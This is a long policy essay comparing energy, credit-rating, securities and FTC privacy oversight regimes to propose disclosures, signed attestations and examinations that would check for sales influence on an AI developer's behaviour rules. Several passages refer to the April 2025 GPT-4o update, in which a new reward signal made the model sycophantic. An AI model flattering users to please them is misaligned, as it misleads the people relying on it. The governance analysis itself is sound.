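FERC first set standards of conduct for gas pipelines in 1988. A federal appeals court upheld them four years later, citing demonstrated abuses, and in 1996 Order 889 extended similar standards to electricity. Order 2004, *Standards of Conduct for Transmission Providers* (2003), merged the two sets and made them much broader. It covered "energy affiliates", such as companies that traded energy or managed transmission capacity, to close what FERC called a loophole. It also required companies to separate their transmission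 staff from everyone at a marketing or energy affiliate, and to post organizational charts.

The gas industry challenged Order 2004, and in 2006 the appeals court threw it out as it applied to pipelines because FERC had no evidence on record of abuse by energy affiliates. Order 717, the 2008 revision, went back to separating people by the work they do. Two trade associations asked FERC to keep the charts, and one wanted them color-coded. FERC declined, reasoning that only marketing affiliates mattered now that the rules no longer covered energy affiliates, and that a chart of the whole corporate family was unnecessary and "an undue burden".

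That reasoning is weaker for an AI developer, because a chart of the people who approve a model's rules might fit on one page, while a utility group may have dozens of affiliates. FERC's broader point still applies, because a chart records people's departments and Order 717 separates people by what they do. For example, a product manager with a growth goal may appear far from the sales department on the chart.

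Order 717 also narrowed a requirement that companies post all waivers and "exercises of discretion". A waiver excuses a customer from something the tariff requires, while an exercise of discretion is a judgment the tariff already allows. Pipeline companies objected that they make such judgments constantly, and FERC agreed to stop requiring them to post these. It still required them to post waivers, but only those that favor an affiliate. An AI developer under the same scheme would publish its exceptions to a refusal rule but not its interpretations of one. It could then please a large customer by wording the rule loosely enough that the customer never needed an exception.

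### Who reads the page, and what a false entry costs

AEP's *FERC Standards of Conduct for Transmission Providers*, the posting page of a large American utility, is a list of links labeled with clause numbers from the regulation. A household customer would get nothing from it. Its likely readers are FERC's staff and competing power sellers. The sellers have money at stake and know when the utility has turned down their requests. The trade associations that wanted the charts back evidently thought the charts were useful. An AI developer's page would also need motivated readers, and the best might be customers who had asked for an exception and been refused.

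It is hard to tell how many breaches the postings reveal. In fiscal 2025 companies sent FERC 153 new reports of their own violations, a count that covers all its rules. Morgan Lewis' *FERC Releases Enforcement Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) notes that the examples of self-reports FERC closed without action included violations of the Standards of Conduct. Those violations may have been trivial. Because the companies reported them, they don't show that an outsider has ever caught a breach by reading a company's website.

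Nobody has to sign the postings. The only certificate in the Standards of Conduct is for employees to confirm that they have completed their training. McGuireWoods (2025) lists a rule under which a signature on a formal filing with FERC certifies that the contents are true to the best of the signer's knowledge, but a page on the company's own website is not a filing. A false posting would still break the posting rule, but FERC would have to find out about it before it could act.

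Credit rating agencies face a stiffer penalty for a false entry. These firms grade how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower often pays for the grade. The U.S. Code's *Registration of nationally recognized statistical rating organizations* requires agencies that register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to describe their organizational structure and conflicts of interest. They do this on the SEC's *Form NRSRO*, which the chief executive or president certifies. Intentional misstatements or omissions may be federal crimes.

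The form's 2009 instructions divide the information between the public and the SEC:

| Public | Not necessarily public |
|---|---|
| Charts of the corporate group, its departments and its managers (Exhibit 4) | The largest customers, with the revenue from each (Exhibit 10) |
| Types of conflict of interest (6) | Audited financial statements (11) |
| Policies for managing conflicts (7) | Revenue by type of service (12) |
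| Number and qualifications of analysts (8) | Total and median pay of analysts (13) |
| The compliance officer's name and background (9) | |

The second column is more useful for most purposes. An outsider with the list of largest customers could check whether those customers get more favorable ratings. Exhibit 13 lists how much analysts earn, but even the SEC can't learn from it whether an analyst's bonus depends on revenue. After registering, the agencies do not have to update these four exhibits on the form.

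In Exhibit 6, a credit rating agency may disclose its conflicts of interest by copying the SEC's standard descriptions, such as that the agency "is paid by issuers or underwriters to determine credit ratings", without adding any detail. Every agency with the same business model can therefore make the same disclosure, whether it manages the conflict well or badly.

*Exhibit 4. Organizational Structure* (2025), from the Japanese rating agency JCR, includes a Global Marketing Department, two Corporate Rating Departments, and the company's president and board. It shows that selling and rating are separate departments, but not whether their staff have ever contacted each other about a client. The SEC evidently found disclosure insufficient, because in 2014 it added a sales-and-marketing conflict to those it prohibits outright.

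### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosing a conflict can also change how people behave. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this with six jars of coins, each worth between $10.01 and $27.06. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the full design. They assigned 147 students to be either estimators or advisors. Advisors examined each jar closely and wrote down a suggested value. Estimators received the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and guessed its value.

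Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, less for guesses further off, and nothing if they were off by more than $5. Some advisors were paid on the same scale, so their interests matched the estimators'. Others earned more the further the estimator guessed above the true value, up to $5.50. For about half of these conflicted advisors, a note in large bold type under the suggestion disclosed the incentive to the estimator. One round, chosen at random, counted for real money.

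| Average per round | Advisor paid for accuracy | Advisor paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Advisor paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Advisor's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

When the note disclosed the conflict, advisors raised their suggestions by another $4. Estimators moved further from the advice, but by less than $2.50, so the warning did not make up for the extra exaggeration. Estimators made larger errors and earned less, while advisors earned more. The increases in advice and error were statistically significant, but the differences in earnings narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold (5.2% for estimators and 7% for advisors).

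Cain offers two explanations for the advisors' behavior. Advisors may exaggerate strategically, to compensate for listeners they expect to discount the advice. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which Cain calls moral licensing. Estimators find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it, even when they know it is unreliable.

Cain points out a weakness in the experiment. Students tended to underestimate the jars, so inflated advice sometimes pushed them closer to the truth and discounting it pushed them away. He therefore ran a second study in which 261 people played the same roles with four Pittsburgh houses that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Each estimator kept the same advisor for all four rounds, and they received feedback in the last two. Conflicted advisors suggested $236,137 on average without disclosure and $255,394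 with it. This time estimators discounted the disclosed advice significantly, which tended to make their estimates more accurate, but the advisors had again become more biased.

Later work has refined this finding more than it has overturned it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, studied strategic exaggeration and moral licensing as ways that disclosure makes advisors more biased. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, gave advisors reputations to protect and concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and may be unnecessary when advisors compete for clients. Other experiments have found that disclosure helps, but Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of those experiments make it unrealistically obvious that the advisor is deliberately lying.

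None of these experiments tested publishing a company's reporting lines. The estimators were students who could respond to a disclosure only by distrusting the advice, whereas a regulator who reads a posting can open an investigation. But the results are a good reason to avoid an AI developer's version of Exhibit 6. A general notice that "commercial considerations may inform our model's behavior" would give users no way to correct for the influence, and it might make staff feel that the influence was permitted. A posting is more useful when it makes claims that someone could check.

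### A sample posting for an AI developer

No current AI law requires a page like the one below, which uses an invented company, person and figures. The company would publish the page every quarter and update it within seven business days of a change.

| Entry | Sample text | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The head of behavior policy approves all refusal rules, reward signals and their weights. The chief executive overruled her once this quarter. | Rules she never proposed because she expected to lose |
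| Reporting line | She reports to the chief safety officer, who reports to the chief executive. Neither she nor the chief safety officer has a revenue, usage or retention target. | What the chief executive says to them in private |
| Pay | No bonus or promotion on the team depends on sales, usage or retention. All 34 members own company shares. | Any effect of the share price on their judgment |
| Transfers | Jane Doe moved from director of enterprise sales to policy lead for health on August 3. | Team members who hope to move to a better-paid product job |
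| Exceptions | Customers spending over $1 million a year made 22 requests, and the team granted 14. Other customers made 39, and the team granted 5. | Whether the needs and safeguards were comparable, and any rule reworded so that no exception was necessary |
| Improper contacts | On July 14 an account director messaged the author of a pending rule about a contract renewal. The message is attached, without the customer's name. | Anything said aloud |

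Most of these entries have a precedent in the energy rules, but the ones on pay and on the chief executive's overrides go further. The exceptions entry is the most revealing, because it shows that the team approved 64% of requests from large customers and 13% of the others. The gap would not prove sales influence, since large customers might have better safeguards, but it would give an outsider a more specific question to ask than an organizational chart usually does.

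The company would also need a no-conduit rule like FERC's, but in the opposite direction. FERC prohibits employees from passing operational secrets to the sellers, whereas an AI developer would prohibit everyone, including product managers and executives, from telling the behavior-policy team what a customer is worth. Like FERC, the developer would have to hold the speaker responsible, because the team can't avoid overhearing things.

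If OpenAI had published such a page in April 2025, it might have raised no concerns, because the GPT-4o update involved no known transfer from sales and no exception for a customer. The approval entry could have usefully shown who accepted the new reward signal, but the page would have had no entry for the user tests that decided the launch.

Informal pressure is the largest gap in this kind of disclosure. FERC's rules let transmission and marketing staff talk about personal matters without any record, which is sensible because the alternative is to monitor social conversation. If they discuss business, they break the rules, but an outsider is unlikely to find out. At an AI developer, the behavior-policy team may feel pressure without any conversation if it has seen a colleague lose a promotion after blocking a popular feature. As FindLaw's *FERC Standards of Conduct and Business Support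 Functions* explains, FERC also accepted early on that responsibility for the two functions merges at some level of management. A shared boss can put pressure on both groups directly.

A developer could log all business contacts between its sales staff and its behavior-policy team and publish the number each quarter. A count of three could mean that sales staff rarely contacted the team, or that they telephoned instead and the calls weren't logged. To tell which, a verifier would have to compare the log with messages, calendars and employees' recollections.

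## Signed attestations and assessors' reports

Nobody has to sign an energy company's posting page, so it can be hard to tell who lied when an entry is false. An attestation names who is making the claim. In the simpler form, an executive signs a statement, for example that no one with a revenue target approved a refusal rule this quarter. In the other form, management makes the statement and an outside firm, usually an accounting firm, tests it and gives an opinion. The executive is in a better position to know what happened, but the outside firm has less reason to hide it.

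### How an outside firm reaches its opinion

Management writes the claim, which accountants call an assertion, and usually picks the criteria for judging it. Management and the firm then agree on which products, offices and decisions the work will cover. To gather evidence, the firm may ask employees whether they follow a procedure, which proves little, or it may inspect the records of particular decisions or repeat the procedure itself. The firm normally concludes that the controls gave "reasonable assurance" in all material respects, which allows for small failures. A contract or a regulator's order determines who may read the full report, and the public often gets a redacted copy or nothing.

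Sampling limits what the firm can find. Suppose a developer granted 400 exceptions to its rules in a year, and eight of them were favors to large accounts. A firm that drew 25 exceptions at random would have about a 41% chance of picking at least one of the favors. To raise that chance to 95%, it would have to draw about 124. Even then, the firm might not recognize a favor when it read the file, because a careful author would have given a respectable reason for the exception.

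In a Type 1 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on controls as of a single date, so a developer could pass on June 30 by adopting a launch veto on June 29. For a Type 2 report, the firm tests whether the controls worked throughout a period, often six months or a year. If no launch in that period gave the team a reason to use its veto, the firm should say that it could not test the veto.

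### The credit-rating attestation, adapted for AI

Credit rating agencies already sign an attestation much like the one an AI developer would need. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the SEC to mandate an attestation with every rating. Under Rule 17g-7 (*§ 240.17g-7 Disclosure requirements* in the Code of Federal Regulations), the person responsible for the rating must state, to the best of their knowledge, that "No part of the credit rating was influenced by any other business activities". They must also state that the rating was based solely on the merits of the borrower or security and was an independent evaluation of credit risk.

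The agency publishes the signed statement with the rating. It needs one for each new rating, upgrade and downgrade, and each time a review leaves a rating unchanged, with an exemption for some foreign business. On the same form, the agency discloses whether the rated company paid for the rating and whether the payer also bought other services from the agency in the past fiscal year. If the agency later discovers that a conflict of interest influenced a rating, it must describe the conflict and its effect when it revises or reaffirms the rating. Separately, under the U.S. Code, the chief executive attests to the agency's report on its internal controls.

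The rule usefully puts the signature close to the decision, and "influenced" is broad enough to cover an informal hint. But the attestation is a claim about motive, and signers only have to report what they know. An analyst could truthfully sign without knowing that a manager had assigned her the rating because she was lenient, and the rule's text does not require her to ask.

An AI developer's version could keep the broad sentence and add checkable facts. In the sample below, the head of behavior policy would sign an attestation for each new rule, change to the reward signal, or customer exception.

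| Statement to sign | What could prove it false |
|---|---|
| To the best of my knowledge, no part of this decision was influenced by expected revenue, usage or retention, except as listed below. | A message giving one of these as a reason |
| I asked everyone who drafted, tested or approved it about contacts with sales and product staff, and I list those contacts below. | A meeting or message missing from the list, or a colleague nobody asked |
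| No one with a revenue, usage or retention target approved it, changed it or set its deadline, except as listed below. | The approval history, read beside that person's goals |
| The written reason applies equally to a user who pays nothing. | A free user with the same need and safeguards whom the team refused |

The attestation needs a space for exceptions because without one, a signer who had an exception to report could only lie or block the decision. An honest signer for the GPT-4o update would have had to list the user signals that outweighed the testers' doubts. That might not have stopped the launch, but it would have recorded the reason for it before anyone knew how it would turn out. A chief executive who overrules the team should be the one to sign.

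Developers adjust reward weights too often for each change to have its own signed statement. One statement per model release, covering every change since the previous release, would be more practical, but it would make each change easier to overlook.

### What stock analysts sign, and what brokers stopped signing

Analysts at investment banks publish opinions on companies that may also hire the bank, and banks have used favorable research to win that business. In 2003 the SEC responded with *Regulation Analyst Certification* (Regulation AC), which requires each research report to include the analyst's certification that the views in it accurately reflect his or her own. The analyst must also certify that no part of his or her pay relates to the specific recommendations, or disclose the payment.

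The certification about pay is easier to check than the one about sincerity, but it covers less than it appears to. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, prohibits paying analysts for particular banking deals. However, *Regulatory Notice 15-30* (2015) explains that analysts must disclose pay based partly on the firm's overall investment-banking revenue, so such pay is evidently allowed. An analyst can therefore certify that her bonus was unrelated to her recommendation while knowing that it rises with the firm's banking revenue. If an AI developer copied the wording, its certification would similarly fail to cover company shares and bonuses tied to company-wide growth.

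The SEC has rarely enforced Regulation AC. When it brought a case in 2016, Compliance Week remarked that things had been "extremely quiet" on the rule for 13 years. The SEC found that Charles Grom, a former Deutsche Bank analyst, had certified a "buy" rating on the retailer Big Lots that did not match his private view. He paid $100,000 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC could make this case because Grom had told colleagues his real opinion. An analyst who kept his doubts to himself would have been much harder to catch, so the scarcity of cases is weak evidence that other analysts were sincere.

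Brokerage firms also used to attest each year that they had written supervisory procedures "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance with the research rules, including the review of analysts' pay. FINRA dropped this attestation requirement in September 2015 but kept the underlying duties. According to the SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2015), FINRA considered the attestation redundant because firms already had a general duty to supervise their staff and certified their compliance processes every year under another rule.

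FINRA had a point, since a second signature on the same procedures adds paperwork but no evidence. The attestation also covered only the design of the procedures, so a firm could sign it truthfully in a year when its bankers were pressuring its analysts. An association of state securities regulators, commenting on the wider rewrite of the rules, called violations in this area "recent and continued", which suggests that years of annual attestations had not solved the problem. The association was objecting to looser rules in general, not to the loss of the attestation.

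FINRA kept a requirement that is more useful to a verifier. A committee without investment bankers must approve each lead analyst's pay every year and document the basis for it. An AI developer could likewise have a committee without product or sales executives approve the behavior-policy team's pay. A verifier could then check a signed claim about pay against the committee's notes.

### Facebook's clean report

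In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, settled a complaint that Facebook had shared information its users thought was private. Facebook promised to run a comprehensive privacy program and to have an independent assessor report on it every two years. David Vladeck, then the FTC's head of consumer protection, said auditors would make sure Facebook and Google, which had a similar order, were "actually meeting the commitments" in their privacy policies.

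In a letter to the FTC, Facebook (2015) described a program of nine assertions, supported by 61 controls. Its assessor, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), tested those controls. PwC left out affiliates that Facebook had bought but ran independently, on the grounds that the order covered only Facebook. It did test Facebook's controls where an affiliate used them. When FTC staff wanted PwC to verify how it had treated acquisitions in its assessment, PwC addressed its reply to Facebook, "our client", for Facebook to pass on. It also offered to speak to the staff directly.

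Meanwhile, an outside researcher had used a quiz app to collect data on millions of Facebook users, mostly in 2014, and had passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook's executives learned of this in December 2015, according to CBS News's report on Mark Zuckerberg's testimony. PwC's next report, which covered February 2015 to February 2017, concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" of protecting users' information.

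It is unclear whether Facebook had told PwC about Cambridge Analytica. More than half of the 54 pages in the public copy are fully redacted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Audit of Facebook’s privacy practices found no problems* (2018). PwC based its opinion on the privacy program "set forth in Management's Assertion", according to the full text reproduced in Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018). PwC may therefore have been right that the controls Facebook listed were working, but the public wanted to know whether anyone had misused the data.

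### The case against such reports, and their defense

Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, argues that these assessments can be circular because the assessor certifies a privacy program on the basis of management's assertion that it is reasonable. She found that Google's assessment amounted to seven points, such as having a written privacy program and employees who worked on it. An assessor could "test" some controls just by interviewing staff. The published version of Google's 2012 assessment was only 22 pages, although the company had dozens of products, and it did not mention a separate FTC case about Google's conduct in the same period.

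Letting the company choose the scope makes this worse. IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy* distinguishes an audit, which measures a company against preset criteria, from an assessment against a standard the company sets itself. Hoofnagle's *Assessing the FTC's Privacy Assessments* adds that policymakers mistakenly believe assessments are as rigorous as formal audits. A weak report may then do harm by shielding the company from blame. Gray cites an FTC commissioner who argued in another case that the agency should not fault a company's data security after an assessor had approved it.

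The assessors have a reasonable defense. The FTC's order required a program "reasonably designed" to address privacy risks, and it let assessors use procedures generally accepted in their profession, which include attestation. An assessor who tests controls does not promise to detect every outsider who breaks the rules. Facebook was also right that its order covered Facebook and not every company it owned. Gray accepts that an attestation with enough detail would look much like an audit. Much of the fault therefore lies with the order, which left too many choices to the company.

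An AI developer could exploit the same choices without lying. It might assert that "the behavior-policy team follows a documented approval process", exclude reward signals from the assessment's scope, and give the assessor a folder of signed approval forms. The assessor could truthfully find that the process operated as described, even if a product executive had dictated half the approvals.

### What changed in the 2019 settlement

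In 2019, the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the 2012 order. Facebook paid $5 billion and accepted a stricter order, which took effect in April 2020. Zuckerberg and Facebook's compliance officers must now each certify every quarter that the company is following its privacy program, and every year that it is complying with the whole order. The FTC said that a false certification would expose them to personal civil and criminal penalties. Facebook's *FTC Agreement Brings Rigorous New Standards for Protecting Your Privacy* (2019) described Zuckerberg's signature as verifying that "we did what we said we would".

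An independent privacy committee of the board approves the compliance officers, and only that committee can remove them, so Zuckerberg can't fire an officer who refuses to sign. An AI developer could protect its head of behavior policy in the same way, which would make refusing to sign much less risky for that person.

The order also requires the assessor to gather facts and run tests itself, without relying primarily on management's assertions. The assessor briefs the privacy committee, and the Justice Department gets copies of the assessments and certifications under the FTC (2019) settlement. Facebook still picked the firm, Protiviti, though the government had to approve the choice.

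Protiviti's first report, which covered six months to April 2021, found that the foundations of the program were in place but that the "gaps and weaknesses" were serious enough to require substantial additional work. In *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, Protti (2021) presented the report as an objective first step and noted that the order required the assessor to identify gaps. As Facebook's chief privacy officer for product, Protti had reason to put it gently, but the point is fair. A young program will have more gaps than a mature one, so the contrast with PwC's clean report doesn't prove that Protiviti was the tougher assessor. The new instructions probably still explain part of the difference.

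In 2023 the FTC used Protiviti's findings to argue that the company, by then called Meta, had not built an effective privacy program. The FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* also alleges misstatements about outside developers' access to data and about a messaging app for children. The FTC proposed barring Meta from releasing new or modified products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the program had no material gaps. A similar rule for AI would give an assessor power over launches, but it would also put the assessor under pressure to issue a clean report, because the company would have so much to gain from one.

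Meta told Insurance Journal (2023) that it had spent "vast resources" on an industry-leading program, and in its formal reply Meta (2024) said it had more than met the order's requirements. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, argued that the FTC was relying on outdated information because the 2021 report was only the first in a series. Meta also sued to stop the FTC from reopening the settlement, and the two sides were still arguing over the reopening in April 2026, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026).

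The chief executive's certifications have had a less visible effect. The FTC's 2023 proposal included no penalty for anyone who had signed one, though this may not mean the FTC excused the signers, because a proceeding to modify an order isn't designed to punish individuals. The public cannot see what the certifications say, what exceptions they list, or whether Zuckerberg ever hesitated before signing.

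### Whether signing changes conduct

The best evidence on signed attestations and outside assessments comes from corporate accounting. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The law requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to certify its financial reports. Management must assess the company's internal controls over its accounts each year, and at larger companies an outside auditor must give its own opinion on those controls. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the violation was willful.

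Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used a natural experiment. Companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares could put off the internal-control requirements, so he compared companies on either side of that line. Those that had to comply reported their earnings more conservatively, as the law intended, but compliance was expensive and on balance reduced the market value of small companies. The result is good evidence that the requirements as a whole changed conduct. It can't isolate the effect of a signature, because compliance also involved a great deal of documentation and testing.

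Outside testing seems to find many of the control deficiencies that companies miss. *Detection and Severity Classifications of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Internal Control Deficiencies* (Bedard and Graham, 2011) found that auditors had detected about three-quarters of the deficiencies that companies had not yet fixed, mostly by testing controls. Companies also tended to rate their own deficiencies as less severe than the auditors did. A behavior-policy team that assessed itself would probably also miss deficiencies and underrate the ones it found.

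Many weak controls pass even when auditors are involved. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that later corrected their accounts because of errors they traced to weak controls. Only about a third had reported the weaknesses at the time. The sample leaves out companies whose errors never came to light, so it can't give the reporting rate for all companies with weak controls. As a rough guide, suppose two-thirds of AI developers without real separation between sales and behavior-policy decisions got a clean report, along with 95% of those with it. A clean report would then raise an outsider's belief that a developer has real separation from 50% to only about 59%.

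*Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015) examined companies that had corrected their accounts. It found no evidence that penalties were more likely for those that had failed to report weaknesses in their internal controls. Companies that had reported them were more likely to face lawsuits and to lose managers and auditors. Perhaps an earlier warning makes it easier to prove that managers knew of the problem. Whatever the reason, an executive who studied this record would have little incentive to list an exception.

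The best-known evidence that signing a form can itself make people more honest is a 2012 paper, which claimed that people report more truthfully when they sign at the top instead of the bottom. Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), who included the original authors, found no such effect in a direct replication with 1,235 people. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021 after other researchers showed that data in one of its experiments were fabricated. The failed replication concerns where people sign, so it doesn't settle whether signing at all has an effect, but it is a reason to doubt that a signed attestation will do much without consequences for signing falsely.

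### What gives a signature force

A signed attestation works only if the signer has something to lose by signing falsely and can't easily plead ignorance. Richard Scrushy, the former head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification under Sarbanes-Oxley. All five of the company's former chief financial officers had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud, but Scrushy said they had hidden it from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Many companies now have subordinates sign statements to support the chief executive's. At an AI developer, whoever chose the reward signals and whoever ran the user tests would each sign one. These statements make it harder for the chief executive to claim ignorance, though they can also shift blame to junior staff.

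Signers can be held personally liable only under a law or an order, and AI developers are mostly not subject to either on this subject. A false public attestation might count as deceiving customers, but existing AI laws cover false statements mainly when they concern catastrophic risk. A company could promise to dismiss anyone who signs a false attestation and take back their bonuses, but the company itself would decide whether to punish someone for a decision that made it money.

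Vague claims protect the signer. If an executive certifies that "commercial considerations do not inappropriately influence model behavior" and some influence later comes to light, the executive can say it was appropriate. A claim such as "no one with a retention target approved this release" is either true or false, and two documents could settle it. But staff can comply with the exact wording and still defeat its purpose, for example by giving the target to the approver's deputy, so the form should also keep the broad sentence about influence.

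The developer would also need to keep drafts, test results, approval histories and messages, including those in private channels where people say what they think, for as long as a regulator could act on a false attestation. If the behavior-policy team's messages are automatically deleted after 30 days, those that could disprove an attestation may be gone before the head of the team signs it at the end of the quarter.

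## Examinations by regulators

An examination is an inspection by a regulator with legal power to demand records and interviews. It can uncover information that the company would have left out of a signed attestation, in which the signer chooses what to disclose.

A regulator's examination would have helped with the GPT-4o update. An examiner could have demanded the approval history of the new reward signal and read the Slack channel where staff discussed sycophancy. The examiner could also have interviewed the testers and the launch managers separately to find out whether both groups remembered the same warning. The pay files would have shown whether anyone's bonus depended on return visits. If examiners can also come back unannounced, the company can't rely on putting things in order for a single visit. An outside accountant might do some of this too, but only as far as the contract with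 the company allows.

The power to demand records also improves sampling. In the earlier example, 400 exceptions included eight favors to large accounts, and a random draw of 25 had about a 41% chance of including one. Suppose an examiner demands records of revenue by customer and finds that 40 of the exceptions, including all eight favors, went to the largest accounts. A random draw of 25 from those 40 is virtually certain to include a favor. The examiner would still have to recognize the favor, but could read the messages behind it and question the person who approved it.

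### One examination, from request to published finding

The SEC must examine every registered credit rating agency at least once a year. Congress ordered closer oversight in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The federal inquiry into the financial crisis blamed the agencies for giving top grades to risky mortgage bonds, as Carrier Management (2013) recounts. By law, each examination covers eight areas:

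- whether the agency follows its own policies, procedures and rating methods
- how it manages conflicts of interest
- how it applies its ethics policies
- its internal supervisory controls
- its governance
- what its compliance officer does
- how it handles complaints
- its policies on what former staff may do after they leave

Nearly all of these would apply to an AI developer with little change. The first would cover whether the behavior-policy team followed its own process, and the last would cover a policy lead who leaves to work for a large customer.

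The SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* lists public reports on these examinations going back to 2011, the newest from April 2026. The previous report (SEC staff, 2025) covers ten examinations that began in late 2023 and ended in September 2024. The staff first assessed the risks at each agency, using earlier findings, tips and complaints, and weaknesses the agency had admitted. They requested records, mostly from 2023, and chose for themselves which rating files to read.

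The staff also interviewed analysts. One medium-sized agency had kept no record of why a rating differed from its model's result, and argued that it didn't need one because the model was not a substantial part of the rating. The staff read the file, talked to the analysts, and concluded that the model was a substantial part. An assessor who accepted management's description would have missed this.

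Each agency then received a private letter with findings and recommendations, and replied in writing. The staff held calls and asked for more documents where necessary. The staff can also refer a case to the SEC's enforcement division. The public report came out in January 2025. The next year's examination checks whether each agency has fixed the problems.

One finding closely resembles what a verifier would look for at an AI developer. At a small agency, a senior employee who helped sell ratings talked to an analyst about the need to act on numerous ratings. Apparently in response, the agency called an unscheduled meeting of its rating committee at short notice. The staff concluded that the employee had taken part in determining the ratings, which the rules prohibit anyone in sales from doing. The agency denied that the conversation was an attempt to influence ratings but accepted that such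 conversations could at least look improper. After outside lawyers investigated, the agency's independent directors sent the employee a warning letter and strengthened the compliance staff.

At the same agency, the staff asked for the recorded outputs of certain rating models and received a newly generated summary instead. Other records were incomplete or wrong. The agency also required its analysts to attest that they had no conflicts of interest, but it didn't require this of everyone else who helped determine ratings.

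### How much the examinations catch

The staff found apparent violations at eight of the ten agencies. They classed three findings as material, which usually means the problem could undermine the quality or objectivity of a rating. Two of the three involved conflicts of interest. One was the salesperson's conversation. In the other, an analyst at a large agency had voted on the rating of a company whose securities the analyst owned. A less serious finding was that one small agency's board had skipped its annual review of pay policies.

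The 2023 examinations found that a small agency measured its analysts' performance in a way that rewarded speed regardless of quality, and the system appeared designed to serve sales goals. It could influence analysts without any salesperson speaking to them, and an organization chart would not have shown it. The agency scrapped the system, but a year later the regulator's staff still saw apparent weaknesses in the agency's controls. An AI developer could create similar pressure by rating its behavior-policy team on how quickly it clears launches.

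These results overstate how much the examiners discovered on their own, because the agencies had reported two of the three material problems to them. Annual examinations may still have helped prompt those reports, since a company has more reason to report a problem when it expects an examiner to look. Conflicts of interest made up only 11.5% of the findings from 2016 to 2021, according to HousingWire's *Nation's credit rating agencies are put under the SEC's microscope*. This may be because sales influence is uncommon at rating agencies, or because it is harder to document than a missing form.

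A case against S&P, one of the three largest agencies, shows why examiners need to read messages as well as count them. In August 2017, S&P's analysts had given a customer preliminary feedback on a mortgage security, and the feedback turned out to contain a calculation error. Over five days, commercial staff pressed the analysts to stick to the feedback. They sent their emails through the compliance department, as S&P's policy required at the time, but some still contained sales arguments. The SEC (2022) found that the content, urgency, number and timing of the messages had made the commercial staff participants in the rating. S&P, which had reported the matter itself, paid $2.5 million without admitting or denying the findings.

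An AI developer that routed all sales requests through a logged channel could have the same problem. The log would show that staff had followed the procedure, even if their messages pressured the team. The S&P case also took five years to become public, and in that time an AI developer would have replaced the model in question many times.

Examinations also depend on the regulator. Congress requires the SEC to assess its own examination procedures every year, and a 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit office, is titled *Securities and Exchange Commission: Updating Assessments of Staff Procedures Could Improve Key Agency Operations*. A referral to enforcement is also a weaker threat when the regulator brings fewer cases. The SEC brought 22% fewer actions in its first full fiscal year under chairman Paul Atkins than in the year before, according to Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In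 Enforcement Actions*, though the agency says the count is an incomplete measure of enforcement.

### Findings without names

The public report doesn't name the agencies behind its findings. It sorts them by revenue into large, medium and small, then numbers them in random order. Because it lists the members of each group, a reader can tell that the salesperson worked at one of four smaller competitors of A.M. Best (Demotech, Egan-Jones, HR Ratings or JCR), but not which one. The other three therefore fall under suspicion too, and customers can't punish the agency responsible.

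The SEC has a fair reason for not naming the agencies, since the findings are the staff's conclusions and no judge or commissioner has ruled on them. Anonymity probably also makes agencies more willing to report their own violations. If the SEC wants to name an agency, it can bring a case, as it did in June 2022 against Egan-Jones and its founder, Sean Egan. The SEC (2022) found that Egan had taken part in a client's rating in 2019 while involved in marketing to that client. He was the agency's chief executive and, according to the SEC's order, its sole owner, so separating the rating and marketing staff below him could not have kept the two roles apart.

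A regulator can also act on information it doesn't publish. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026) reports that when Egan-Jones applied to rate government debt and asset-backed securities, the SEC raised doubts about its resources and cited "other non-public information". In August the SEC declined the application. Egan-Jones (2026) responded that it expected to address any concerns and that its existing registrations were unaffected. The public doesn't know what the information was or whether it came from examinations.

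Anonymity would work less well for AI. There are so few leading developers that readers could often guess the company from a detail about its product. A regulator would have to leave out useful details or accept that it was effectively identifying the company. It might do better to publish each company's results alongside its reply.

The rating-agency law also bars the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. Examiners can check whether a salesperson influenced a rating, but not whether the rating was right. A similar limit would let a government check for sales influence at an AI developer without deciding what a chatbot may say about politics or sex. But a bad rule would pass if the company adopted it properly. People may also read a clean report on an AI developer as an endorsement of its model. The SEC's staff stress that registration is not a "seal of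 approval", but US insurance regulators have worried about their own "blind reliance" on ratings from registered agencies.

### Separating auditors from consultants in Britain

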